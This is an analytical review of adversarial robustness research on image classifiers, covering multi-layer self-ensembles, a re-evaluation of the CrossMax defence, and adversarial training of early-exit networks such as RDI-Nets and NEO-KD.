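Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) make the strongest claim for the robustness of intermediate layers in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They fine-tuned a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained linear classifiers on the features at many depths. These classifiers are in effect early exits. They then perturbed images, within a limit of 8/255, to change the label at the final layer. Accuracy fell only slightly at most earlier layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few. When the network labelled an attacked image of a dog as a car, the features halfway through were still mostly dog-like.

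Haque and Yang found nearly the opposite. Their attacks on the final output usually changed the label at the first exit. Their networks were much shallower, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also used a different measure, recording the first exit whose label differed from the original prediction, which may include weak exits that already disagreed before the attack.

Another result in the same paper matters more for a white-box attacker. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked individual intermediate layers, accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. Intermediate layers are therefore no harder to fool than the last one when they are attacked directly. An early-exit network takes its label from a single layer, which the attacker can target.

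Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence combines many layers, so that an attacker has to fool several at once. In tests on the ResNet and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), simply averaging the layers' raw scores did not help. Without adversarial training or any change to the input, both the average and the final layer alone lost their robust accuracy at a limit of around 3/255.

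Their alternative to averaging, CrossMax, kept some accuracy at 5/255. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer dominates just because its numbers are large. Then it subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives that class, so that a class can't win because of one layer's very high score. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers. If an attacker raises one layer's score for the wrong class, the third-highest score may then come from a different layer, which the attacker has to target next.

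The full defence also gives the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against the version of AutoAttack for randomised models was 41% with the multi-resolution input alone, 53% when CrossMax across layers was added, and 72% when three such networks were combined. On CIFAR-100, the same three setups reached 25%, 46% and 48%. The 48% was achieved without adversarial training and was above the best published result at the time.

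### The defence under stronger attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports much lower figures. Training the defence with the released code gives a weaker model than the one behind the 72% figure. The paper attacks this weaker model on 100 test images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Each attack in the middle rows of the table adds to the one above it.

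| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The most effective step added to PGD on both datasets was to compute the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then apply it to the real defence. CrossMax was therefore masking gradients. Attacking the averaged version resembles the average attack on an early-exit network, because both target all the layers together. One test for masking used a rebuilt last layer that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it for only 60% of images.

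The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that its perturbations were too large. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

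Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model combining all 54 layers that have classifiers. This is compatible with 13.6% for the weaker model, and both are far below 48%. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see, citing a lecture audience that chose the attacker's label for two perturbed images. This is weak evidence, because the audience judged only two images and chose from a short list of answers.

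A robust accuracy of 11 to 14% is still higher than an ordinary network usually achieves at this limit. The altered input, the random noise and the combination of layers may all contribute, but the results of these attacks do not show how much each one does. The defence also saves no computation compared with its backbone, because it uses layers throughout the network for every image.

### When the attacker knows the exits

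In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) revived a simpler form of the claim that middle layers are robust. They computed the average features of each class at each block of an ordinary ResNet-18. Each block assigns an image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's features. A detector sends suspicious images to a vote among three middle blocks, and all other images get the network's usual label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 46.1%, close to the 50.7% they obtained with adversarial training, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 80%.

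However, the perturbations targeted the network's usual output, which the method ignores for images it flags as suspicious, so the 46.1% measures how poorly an attack on the last layer transfers to the middle ones. Sun and colleagues also chose the three blocks by their accuracy on adversarial images. An attacker who knew the method would target those blocks and the detector. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found zero accuracy at directly attacked layers, which suggests that little of the 46.1% would remain.

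*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that saves computation within each layer instead of exiting early. Each block selects which image patches to process. On ImageNet100, the paper reports an average gain of 27% over a standard vision transformer across twelve attacks, without adversarial training. At one setting, the network also used 35% fewer operations and had higher clean accuracy (81.9% against 80.9%).

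Choosing whether to process or skip a patch is a hard step, like an exit threshold, so a gradient-based attack can make the network look more robust than it is unless the attack replaces that step with a smooth substitute. The network also combines information from several scales before choosing patches, which could improve robustness even if it processed every patch. The result is therefore not clear evidence that dynamic inference itself protects a network.

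Ordinary early-exit networks have low accuracy in white-box tests. The average attack reduced the accuracy of Hong and colleagues' VGG-16 and ResNet-56 to 10% or less, and Hu and colleagues' early-exit networks had almost no robust accuracy before adversarial training. These attacks did not account for the exit rule, so an attack that did could reduce accuracy further.

A patience rule may protect the network better, because one perturbation has to produce the same wrong label at several exits in a row. But averaging the predictions from an ordinary ResNet's layers gave no clear advantage over using its last layer alone. Adding classifiers is therefore not enough if a single perturbation can fool them together, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

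## How is adversarial training combined with early exits?

Adversarial training of a network with several exits requires deciding which exits the perturbations should target and how much each exit's loss should count. Hu and colleagues were the first to adversarially train a network that chooses its exit for each input. Under the attacks they used, their Robust Dynamic Inference Networks (RDI-Nets) were about as robust as adversarially trained backbones and used 27 to 34% less computation.

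### Building and training an RDI-Net

Hu and colleagues used a small convolutional network (SmallCNN) as the backbone for MNIST (handwritten digits), and ResNet-38 and MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10. They placed side branches, each ending in a small classifier, at roughly equal distances along each backbone. On the CIFAR-10 backbones, the branches add less than 2% to the computation. An image that runs through all of ResNet-38 takes 79.42 million FLOPs without exits and at most 81.0 million with them.

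The training loss adds up a clean and an adversarial loss at every exit:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \left[ L(f_i(x), y) + L(f_i(x^{adv}), y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean training image, $x^{adv}$ is its perturbed copy, and $w_i$ is the weight of exit $i$. Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed copies only. Including the clean image helps preserve clean accuracy, but the perturbed copy still has more influence when its loss is higher. For example, if an exit gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the copy, the two losses are 0.11 and 0.92.

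All exits of SmallCNN have the same weight in the training loss. On the CIFAR-10 networks, later exits have larger weights than earlier ones, although BranchyNet's AlexNet did better with larger weights on earlier exits. A large weight on the final exit protects accuracy on images that need the whole network, but it gives early exits less influence over the layers they share with the final exit.

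Hu and colleagues use BranchyNet's exit rule, in which an image stops at the first exit where the entropy is below a threshold. Their paper's appendix mistakenly gives high entropy as the condition for stopping, which would release the images with the least certain predictions. They chose the thresholds by looking at the share of validation images that stopped at each exit, and let the middle exits take somewhat more images than the early ones.

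### Which exits to attack during training

The loss formula does not specify how to compute $x^{adv}$. Hu and colleagues compared three methods: a single attack on the final exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. They tested each seven-exit ResNet-38 with their nine attacks and called the lowest accuracy the worst case.

Attacking only the final exit during training is the simplest choice, because one would train the backbone the same way. But the resulting network's worst-case robust accuracy was only 5.58%, under an attack on the second exit. Every exit was trained on perturbed images, but all the perturbations were designed to mislead the final exit. The second exit has its own classifier and uses much earlier features, so different perturbations harm it most, and these were rare in training.

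The network trained against the average attack was much better, with 40.5% accuracy under max-average. Training against max-average gave the best worst case, 43.32%.

The experiments in *NEO-KD* show a larger difference between these two choices. They used seven-exit MSDNets on CIFAR-100, with seven PGD steps in training and 50 in testing. Under the max-average attack, accuracy averaged over the exits was 27.1% after plain adversarial training with that attack and 20.6% after training with the average attack. Max-average training also gave higher accuracy under the average attack, by about 2 to 7 points, for every method with results for both kinds of training. This suggests that the difference isn't only due to networks resisting the attack they trained on.

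Training with the average attack gave poor results, but not because the attack was weak. With 100 steps, it reduced the max-average-trained network's accuracy to 18.1%, compared with 27.1% under the max-average attack. The average attack may have been too strong for these narrow versions of MSDNet to learn from, since small networks can fail to fit strong perturbations at all, but the paper does not test this explanation.

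After adversarial training, later exits can be more accurate on clean images without being more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean accuracy of a five-exit MSDNet rose from 43.1% at the first exit to 50.7% at the final one, but robust accuracy under the max-average attack was 31.3% and 31.6% at the same two exits. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell with depth, from 28.0% to 24.8%. The paper attributes this to the max-average attack, which tends to select perturbations aimed at later exits because they raise the total loss more. The early exits may look relatively robust because this attack rarely targets them.

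### What the three backbones gained

The table compares each RDI-Net, trained against max-average, with its backbone after ordinary adversarial training. The attack is PGD, with a perturbation limit, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Backbone | Robust accuracy, backbone | Robust accuracy, RDI-Net | MFLOPs, backbone | MFLOPs, RDI-Net | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
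| SmallCNN (MNIST) | 96.31% | 96.43% | 9.25 | 6.08 | 34.3% |
| ResNet-38 (CIFAR-10) | 42.29% | 43.32% | 79.42 | 57.81 | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV2 (CIFAR-10) | 46.92% | 46.99% | 86.91 | 60.84 | 30.0% |

The paper's abstract claims savings of over 30%, along with better accuracy and robustness. Only SmallCNN clearly exceeds 30%. MobileNetV2 saves almost exactly 30%, and ResNet-38 saves 27.2%.

The robustness gains are between 0.07 and 1.03 points, small enough to depend on how one counts successful attacks. Hu and colleagues' worst case is the lowest average accuracy under any one attack, and an attacker who picks the best attack for each image does at least as well. Suppose there are ten images, and the network classifies images 1 to 5 correctly under one attack and images 4 to 8 under another. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the worst case is also 50%. But the network classifies only images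 4 and 5 correctly under both, so an attacker who tries both attacks on every image reduces accuracy to 20%.

This stricter count could erase the RDI-Nets' lead. For ResNet-38, the lead of 1.03 points is 103 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it would disappear if the eight other attacks together fooled 103 images that the strongest one missed. Seven such images would be enough for MobileNetV2, and twelve for SmallCNN. The backbone has only one output, so it would face one attack in this comparison. A fair test would attack it several times too, for instance by starting PGD from nine random points, and that would probably lower its accuracy a little. The table is therefore good evidence that the RDI-Nets roughly matched their backbones under these attacks, but not that exits made them more robust.

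Xu and colleagues also tested networks that always ran to the final exit, which helps show how exits affect a backbone during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a four-exit ResNet-18 had 50.7% accuracy under PGD-20, against 49.8% for the same backbone without exits. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a five-exit VGG-16 had 42.3%, against 43.4% without exits. Adding exits changed the robustness of the final output by about one percentage point in either direction, which is as large as the biggest lead in Hu and colleagues' results.

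### Why robust networks exit later

With ordinary training, the early-exit ResNet-38 used 63% less computation than its backbone. After adversarial training against the max-average attack, it used only 27% less, and its average computation per image rose from about 29 to 58 MFLOPs.

The network saves less because adversarial training makes it less confident. Suppose that the perturbations in training make 40% of a certain group of cat images look exactly like dogs to an early exit, and that the same number of dog images look like those cats. Of the images in which the exit now sees a cat, only 60% are cats. The cross-entropy loss is lowest if the exit gives "cat" a probability of 0.6:

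$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.67$$

If the exit gave "cat" a probability of 0.95 instead, its average loss would be 1.23. Adversarial training therefore penalises confidence that an attack can exploit. With an entropy threshold of 0.3, an image with an output of (0.95, 0.05) stops at the exit because its entropy is 0.20, while an image with an output of (0.6, 0.4) has an entropy of 0.67 and continues.

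Adversarial training also makes a network less confident on clean images. A robust network has to give similar outputs for all the allowed perturbations of an image, so its probabilities can't change sharply over a small distance. An image that is fairly close to another class then gets a moderate probability even without an attack. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that a VGG-16 exited later on clean images after adversarial training. The effect is probably strongest at the first exits, which have the fewest layers to separate the classes.

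Looser thresholds could recover part of the lost saving in computation. A robust exit that gives its label a probability of 0.7 may be right as often as an ordinary exit that gives 0.95, so the same threshold can be needlessly strict for the robust network. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds for each network and plot its accuracy against its average computation per input. The average computation that Hu and colleagues report also varies with the attack, so a saving measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

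Hu and colleagues argue that these savings are consistent with the view that an accurate and robust classifier needs a large model, because their network keeps its full capacity. Some clean and perturbed images still need every layer, but others are easy enough to stop early, so images use less of the network on average. Keeping the full network limits the benefit, however, because the device must still store all of it and be fast enough for the images that reach the end. A smaller or pruned robust model would also save memory.

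### The extra cost of training

The best defence in Hu and colleagues' experiments is also the most expensive to train. Max-average requires one PGD run per exit for every batch of training images. If seven exits are evenly spaced, an attack on exit $i$ has to run only $i/7$ of the network, so the total cost relative to one attack on the final exit is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7}{7} = 4$$

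If the code always runs the whole network, computation increases sevenfold instead of fourfold. In both cases, the trainer must also run each of the seven perturbed copies through all the exits to find the copy with the highest mean loss. The average attack avoids most of this extra computation.

The same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for a network with four evenly spaced exits. Xu and colleagues' timings on a four-exit ResNet-18 correspond to a factor of about 3.5. They timed attacks during evaluation, but adversarial training repeats the same kind of attack on every image in every pass through the data.

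The extra computation for training matters more on large datasets. *NEO-KD* trained its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks for 150 passes through the data. For ImageNet, it fine-tuned an already trained network for ten passes, because training from the beginning took too long. Early exits can therefore reduce the computation needed to use a robust model while increasing the computation needed to train it. An operator who makes millions of predictions may save more computation than the extra training required, but one who retrains the model often may not.

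### Single-step training and its collapse

The number of attack steps is the other large factor in the cost of training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Fast Adversarial Training in Multi-Exit Network*, replaced PGD with the single-step attack FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

FGSM would find the strongest perturbation within the limit if the loss were linear in the input. It computes one gradient, while a seven-step PGD attack computes seven. For the four-exit ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues measured 3.1 milliseconds per image for max-average with FGSM, less than a quarter of the time it took with PGD-20.

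But the network can learn to resist the single-step attack without becoming robust. Suppose that, in the direction of the gradient, the loss is 0.3 on the clean image, 4.0 after a change of 4/255 and 0.4 after a change of 8/255. FGSM moves straight to 8/255, where the loss is barely higher than on the clean image. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Training on the FGSM images does not penalize that peak.

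This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen suddenly. In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with FGSM lost almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks after 20 passes through the data. Accuracy under FGSM can stay high throughout, so someone who tests only with that attack may not notice the failure.

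Chen and colleagues thought early exits could help because depth seemed to make the collapse more likely. *MSD AT [Kor]*, Woo Jin Jeon's review of their paper, describes the evidence. The features of a clean image and its perturbed copy grew further apart with depth. In a five-exit MSDNet, the last three exits began losing accuracy partway through training, while the first two did not. Images that stop at the first two exits therefore avoid the part of the network that collapses.

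*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this explanation. It found that early layers become distorted sooner and more severely than later ones. The collapse can also happen in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it doesn't require depth. The findings may be compatible, since Lin and colleagues looked at changes within layers and Chen and colleagues looked at the accuracy of exits. A small distortion in an early layer might grow as it passes through later ones. The early exits might also protect the layers below them by training those layers directly. These experiments don't establish either possibility.

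Stopping early does nothing for the images that go on to the later exits. For those, Chen and colleagues added a penalty on the weights of each exit's last layer, because exits that collapsed had larger weights than exits that did not. The penalty has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \|W_i\|^2$$

where $W_i$ contains the classifier weights at exit $i$ and $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-100, with seven exits, they used 0.1 for the first three and 0.15 for the other four.

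An exit's last layer multiplies its features by these weights to get a score for each class. With smaller weights, a given change in the features changes the scores less, but this does not directly make the exit robust. Halving all the weights also halves every score (ignoring constant terms), so the highest score stays the highest and the exit gives every clean and perturbed image the same label as before. Any gain in robustness must come from the way the penalty changes the rest of training.

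Smaller weights lower the exit's confidence. For example, halving scores of 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0 reduces the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74. With a threshold of 0.9, the image stops at the exit in the first case and continues in the second. The penalty can therefore reduce the computation that early exits save unless the operator also adjusts the thresholds.

According to Jeon, the method was about as robust as the leading alternatives on CIFAR-10, or more robust, and did well under AutoAttack. It took about half as long to train as TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly less robust than TRADES. It took about three times as long to train as Free-8, another method for speeding up adversarial training.

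The weight penalty did less well in the *NEO-KD* experiments, which judged it by what it was designed to do. The table gives accuracy under the max-average attack, averaged over the exits.

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | With the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.1% | 19.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The penalty lowered robust accuracy on all four datasets, by ten points on CIFAR-10. However, these networks apparently trained on seven-step PGD attacks, which are much less likely to cause the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent. The results are a reason not to add the penalty to multi-step training, but they don't show whether it helps with single-step training, which Chen and colleagues designed it for.

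### Other training methods

Trainers can also change the adversarial loss. Xu and colleagues tried several on an early-exit VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The network used a randomly chosen set of exits for each prediction. Standard PGD training gave 75.2% clean accuracy and 46.1% under AutoAttack, while TRADES gave 81.8% and 47.8%. Under PGD-20, standard training did better, with 50.6% against 48.3% for TRADES, so the better loss depends on the attack. Because the exits were chosen at random, the results do not show how either loss affects how much computation a confidence threshold saves.

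A related conflict between exits arises in ordinary early-exit training. To address it, Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks*, let a deeper exit influence the shared layers only when the exits before it fail on an image. Training then more closely matches actual use, where most images never reach the deeper exits. The method raised accuracy and reduced the average computation per image on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Indian Pines (aerial images of farmland).

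Those results are for clean images. Under attack, a deeper exit can't correct an early exit's confident mistake, because the image never reaches the deeper exit. An adversarial version would have to correct such mistakes at the early exit itself.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks* (Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho, 2026) adds exits one at a time instead of training them all together. Training a new exit can damage the earlier ones by changing the layers they share, so the paper proposes two ways to preserve what the earlier exits have learned. Both improved the accuracy of early exits on clean images.

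Sequential training could reduce the computation adversarial training needs at each stage, because the trainer would attack only the newest exit, with one PGD run per batch. But Hu and colleagues' worst result, 5.58%, came from a network trained only on attacks against its final exit. A sequential method would have to preserve the earlier exits' robustness as well as their clean accuracy. That probably means continuing to attack them, and each exit attacked again adds back some of the computation.

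## Can exits be trained so that one perturbation does not fool them all?

Adversarial training against the max-average attack makes the exits more robust, but its loss has no term that discourages them from failing together. *NEO-KD* (Ham, Park and colleagues, 2023) adds two terms for this purpose. The method raised robust accuracy by about 1.5 to 5 points on four photo datasets. Each exit became harder to fool, but there is little sign that the exits fail more independently.

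### Measuring transfer between exits

Transfer is the rate at which a perturbation aimed at one exit also fools another. Ham and colleagues measured it on seven-exit MSDNets trained on CIFAR-100. They took the test images that all seven exits classified correctly, ran a single attack with PGD-50 on each exit, and recorded how often each set of perturbed images fooled each exit.

With plain adversarial training, an attack fooled the exit it targeted on 77% of images on average and each of the other exits on 24%. Attacks transferred less between exits that were further apart. An attack on exit 1 fooled exit 2 on 29% of images but exit 7 on only 13%, while an attack on exit 6 fooled exit 7 on 42%. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a four-exit ResNet-18 that always took its label from the third exit. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 46% when the attack targeted the third exit, 57% when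 it targeted the fourth, 66% for the second and 75% for the first.

An attack on exit 3 also distorts the input to every later block, but it uses no gradients from those blocks, so they may amplify or remove the distortion.

Transfer matters most when the attacker has to guess the exit, as can happen in anytime prediction. If all seven exits of the plainly trained network are equally likely, the attacker does best by targeting the fourth, which succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 73 to 82% when the attacker knows the exit.

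### Copying the final exit

Knowledge distillation trains one classifier, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In early-exit networks, the final exit often serves as the teacher for the earlier ones, which is called self-distillation. This improves accuracy on clean images because the final exit usually gives the best predictions.

Ham and colleagues combined self-distillation with adversarial training, so that each earlier exit learned to match the final exit on the same clean or perturbed image. On CIFAR-100, the mean transfer rate of attacks between exits rose from 23.68% to 33.36%, although direct attacks succeeded slightly less often. An attack on exit 6 now fooled exit 7 on 63% of images.

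A teacher's probabilities also show the student which wrong answers are closest to the right one. If the final exit assigns an image a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, every exit learns that dog is the closest wrong answer. The exits may then rely on the same features to tell cats from dogs, and a perturbation that changes those features can fool all of them.

Self-distillation also lowered robust accuracy in most of the tests. On CIFAR-100, under the max-average attack, robust accuracy averaged over the exits fell from 27.1% to 24.3%. The final exit fell the most, from 24.8% to 19.3%, even though it was the teacher.

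Distillation does not always have this effect. Ham and colleagues also tried a method in which only the final exit is a student, and it learns to give a perturbed image the same output it gives the clean one. This raised the average on CIFAR-100 slightly, to 28.0%.

### Learning from neighbouring exits

One of the two terms in *NEO-KD*, neighbour distillation, gives each exit its own teacher. The network first classifies the clean image at every exit. For exit $i$, the method averages the outputs of that exit and the exits on either side, and trains exit $i$ to give this average on the perturbed image:

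$$\mathrm{NKD}_i = L\left(f_i(x^{adv}),\ \frac{f_{i-1}(x) + f_i(x) + f_{i+1}(x)}{3}\right)$$

Here the loss $L$ compares the exit's output with a full set of target probabilities instead of a single correct label. The first and final exits have only one neighbour, so each of their targets is the average of two outputs.

Averaging the outputs of several exits gives a more accurate target than most single exits would, and each exit in a seven-exit network gets a different target. But the targets overlap. For example, exit 3 learns from exits 2, 3 and 4, and exit 4 learns from exits 3, 4 and 5, so their targets have two of three outputs in common.

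### Giving each exit different wrong classes

The other term, orthogonal distillation, is meant to separate the exits further. It also trains each exit to reproduce clean outputs on perturbed images, but the target is only that exit's own clean output, with most of the wrong classes removed. Each wrong class stays in the target of at most one exit.

Suppose a network has three exits and four classes (cat, dog, frog and truck), and the image shows a cat. There are three wrong classes, so each exit keeps one. The probabilities below are invented and are listed in the same order as the classes.

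| Exit | Output on the clean image | Wrong class kept | Target for the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Dog | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 | Frog | 0.90, 0, 0.10, 0 |
| 3 | 0.76, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 | Truck | 0.95, 0, 0, 0.05 |

For exit 1, the method sets frog and truck to zero and divides the remaining 0.60 and 0.20 by their sum. The wrong-class parts of the three targets are orthogonal, so the dot product of any two is zero. With $C$ classes and $N$ exits, each exit keeps $\lfloor (C-1)/N \rfloor$ wrong classes, or 3 for the CIFAR-10 network and 14 for the CIFAR-100 network.

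If exit 1 tends to confuse a perturbed cat with a dog and exit 2 with a frog, an attacker may struggle to push both towards the same mistake. However, the method reassigns the wrong classes at random on every pass through the training data, to avoid biasing the classifiers. If exit 1's clean output stays the same, its average target over many passes is about (0.82, 0.08, 0.07, 0.03), which is a more confident version of that output with the wrong classes in the same order. Because the loss is linear in the target, the average loss over those passes equals the loss for this average target. No exit therefore has a lasting speciality, and any separation between exits has to come from differences within a single pass.

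The complete loss adds both terms to the clean and adversarial losses:

$$L_{total} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[L(f_i(x), y) + L(f_i(x^{adv}), y) + \gamma_i\left(\alpha\,\mathrm{NKD}_i + \beta\,\mathrm{EOKD}_i\right)\right]$$

$\mathrm{EOKD}_i$ is the orthogonal term, and $\gamma_i$ is 1 for early exits and 1.5 for some later ones in the larger networks. Ham and colleagues tried 13 pairs of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the pair with the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test images. They report results on the same images, so the reported gain on CIFAR-100 is probably a little too high.

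### Results on photographs

Ham and colleagues tested MSDNets with three exits on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100, and five on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They trained the networks against the max-average attack with seven PGD steps and tested them with 50 steps. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR networks and 2/255 for the Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks. In the table, every exit classifies every test image, and the figures are averages over the exits.

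| Dataset | Attack | Plain adversarial training (%) | With self-distillation (%) | NEO-KD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 40.04 | 39.71 | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max-average | 45.91 | 44.69 | 48.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 18.13 | 18.06 | 22.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Max-average | 27.12 | 24.26 | 28.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Average | 27.61 | 28.27 | 30.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Max-average | 31.84 | 30.74 | 33.30 |
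| ImageNet | Average | 25.58 | 23.57 | 29.98 |
| ImageNet | Max-average | 30.45 | 28.43 | 32.37 |

NEO-KD has the highest average in every row. On Tiny ImageNet, it did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 49.0% with NEO-KD and 48.5% without it.

The size of the gain depends on the attack used in training. When both CIFAR-100 networks were trained against the average attack instead, NEO-KD's lead under the max-average attack was only about one percentage point (21.6% versus 20.6%).

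This also affects a comparison with TEAT, a training method designed for single-output networks. Ham and colleagues adapted TEAT to networks with several exits by training against the average attack. The better of its two versions reached 25.1% on CIFAR-100 under the max-average attack, which they compared with 29.0% for NEO-KD trained against max-average. When NEO-KD was trained against the average attack, as TEAT was, it reached only 21.6%, so its apparent advantage may come from the attack used in training.

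### The two parts separately

Neighbour distillation and orthogonal distillation worked better together than alone. On CIFAR-10, under the average attack, neighbour distillation alone raised robust accuracy from 40.0% to 41.0%, and orthogonal distillation alone lowered it to 39.0%. Using both raised it to 44.2%. Ham and colleagues attribute this to their different roles, but the experiment does not show how they help each other.

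Another test varied which clean outputs were used to teach each exit. Accuracy was 40.5% when each exit learned only from its own clean output, 44.2% when neighbouring exits' outputs were included, and 40.1% when every exit learned from the average of all the outputs. Ham and colleagues attribute the last result to the extra dependence among exits that a shared target creates.

However, this network has only three exits, so the middle exit's neighbours are all the other exits. The middle exit therefore had the same target in both cases, but its accuracy was 45.4% when targets averaged only neighbouring exits and 41.6% when they averaged all exits. The difference could come from the layers it shares with the other two exits, because their targets did change. It could also come from chance differences between training runs, and the published averages don't include a measure of that variation.

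NEO-KD also changes how robustness varies with depth. On CIFAR-100, under the max-average attack, plain training left the final exit three points less robust than the first. With NEO-KD, robust accuracy rose from 28.4% at the first exit to 30.1% at the fifth, but the last two blocks added computation and lowered it to 28.5% at the final exit. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 27.9% at the first exit and 35.6% at the final one.

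### Whether the exits fail separately

Mean transfer on CIFAR-100 fell from 23.68% with plain training to 20.12% with NEO-KD. But direct attacks also succeeded less often, and a perturbation that fails against the exit it targets is less likely to fool other exits. The last column of the table therefore divides transfer by direct success.

| Training | Direct success (%) | Transfer to other exits (%) | Transfer ÷ direct success |
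|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 77.2 | 23.7 | 0.31 |
| With self-distillation | 74.6 | 33.4 | 0.45 |
| With neighbour distillation | 65.1 | 22.8 | 0.35 |
| NEO-KD | 60.8 | 20.1 | 0.33 |

Self-distillation clearly made the exits fail together more often. NEO-KD avoided most of that increase, but its ratio of transferred to direct attack success was no lower than with plain training. NEO-KD mainly made each exit harder to fool when attacked directly. The ratio is a rough measure because each network was tested on the images that all its own exits classified correctly, and these sets may differ in difficulty.

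The improvement is still useful against an attacker who has to guess which of the seven exits will be used. The best single attack would now succeed 28% of the time, compared with 34% after plain training and 44% after self-distillation. Low transfer between exits gives less protection when a confidence threshold chooses the exit, because one confidently wrong exit can be enough for the attack to succeed.

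### What the computational saving means

Ham and colleagues report that NEO-KD saves 48.24% of the computation on CIFAR-10 and 81.60% on CIFAR-100 compared with the same early-exit network, MSDNet, after plain adversarial training. Under the average attack on CIFAR-10, the plain network's robust accuracy peaked at 41.21%, when it used 20.46 million FLOPs per image. NEO-KD reached the same accuracy with 10.59 million.

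A small gain in accuracy can produce a large saving of this kind, because the plain network's robust accuracy hardly increases with depth. Its three exits were 38.0%, 41.4% and 40.7% accurate under the same attack. NEO-KD's first exit was 41.7% accurate, so NEO-KD could match the plain network's best result by stopping every image there, without choosing an exit for each input. On CIFAR-100, under an average attack with PGD-100, NEO-KD's first exit was 20.4% accurate and the plain network's best exit was 19.4% accurate.

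The saving therefore comes from training that makes the first exits more robust. Ham and colleagues did not test a robust single-output backbone, so their results do not show how much computation an early-exit network saves compared with one. A small single-output network as deep as the first exit would be another natural comparison.

When confidence was high enough to stop at an exit, the networks in this test labeled the image by averaging that exit's prediction with those of all the earlier exits. Ham and colleagues added this step because the later exits were often less robust. Averaging adds almost no computation, since the earlier predictions already exist, but it may account for part of the accuracy.

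### When AutoAttack is the weaker attack

Ham and colleagues also tested two stronger attacks on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. They adapted both to seven exits by using the average loss, or the average difference in scores, across the exits. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the exits.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training (%) | NEO-KD (%) |
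|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 18.05 | 22.82 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 36.49 | 39.35 |
| AutoAttack | 37.98 | 39.35 |

On a single-output network, AutoAttack almost always gives a lower accuracy than PGD. Here it gives NEO-KD an accuracy 16.5 points higher, because the adapted attacks count a perturbed image as adversarial only if it fools all seven exits.

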